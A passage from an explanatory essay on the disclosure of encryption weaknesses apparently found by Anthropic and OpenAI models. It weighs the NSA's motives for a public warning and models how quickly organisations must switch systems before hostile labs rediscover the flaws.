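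Yet the US government learned of the weaknesses before almost anyone else, and the National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, the agency might be able to read foreign traffic it recorded years ago, and changing the standard later would not protect that traffic. Keeping such a weakness secret can also harm the country that keeps it. In 2017 hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows that the NSA had reportedly built for its own use, and other attackers soon used it in software that disrupted British hospitals.

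The public warning is the best evidence that safety was an important motive. On 2 December, three days before the companies spoke, three US agencies including the NSA announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A government that cared only about spying would have said nothing, because every foreign ministry that changes its encryption in response becomes harder to spy on. The government may also have thought that the secret wouldn't last, since two companies had found the weaknesses independently and, as they said in their statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

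As with the head start for defenders in Commey's analysis, the value of withholding the methods depends on how quickly everyone else changes systems. Suppose an organisation takes an average of two years to switch, a hostile laboratory takes an average of one year to find the same weaknesses, and each has a constant chance of finishing at any time. Only a third of organisations would switch before the laboratory succeeded. If they switched in six months on average, two thirds would. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, but a small hospital or a poor country's tax office will probably take much longer. Control for safety would mean also helping such organisations switch, including those in countries that the US government regards as rivals.
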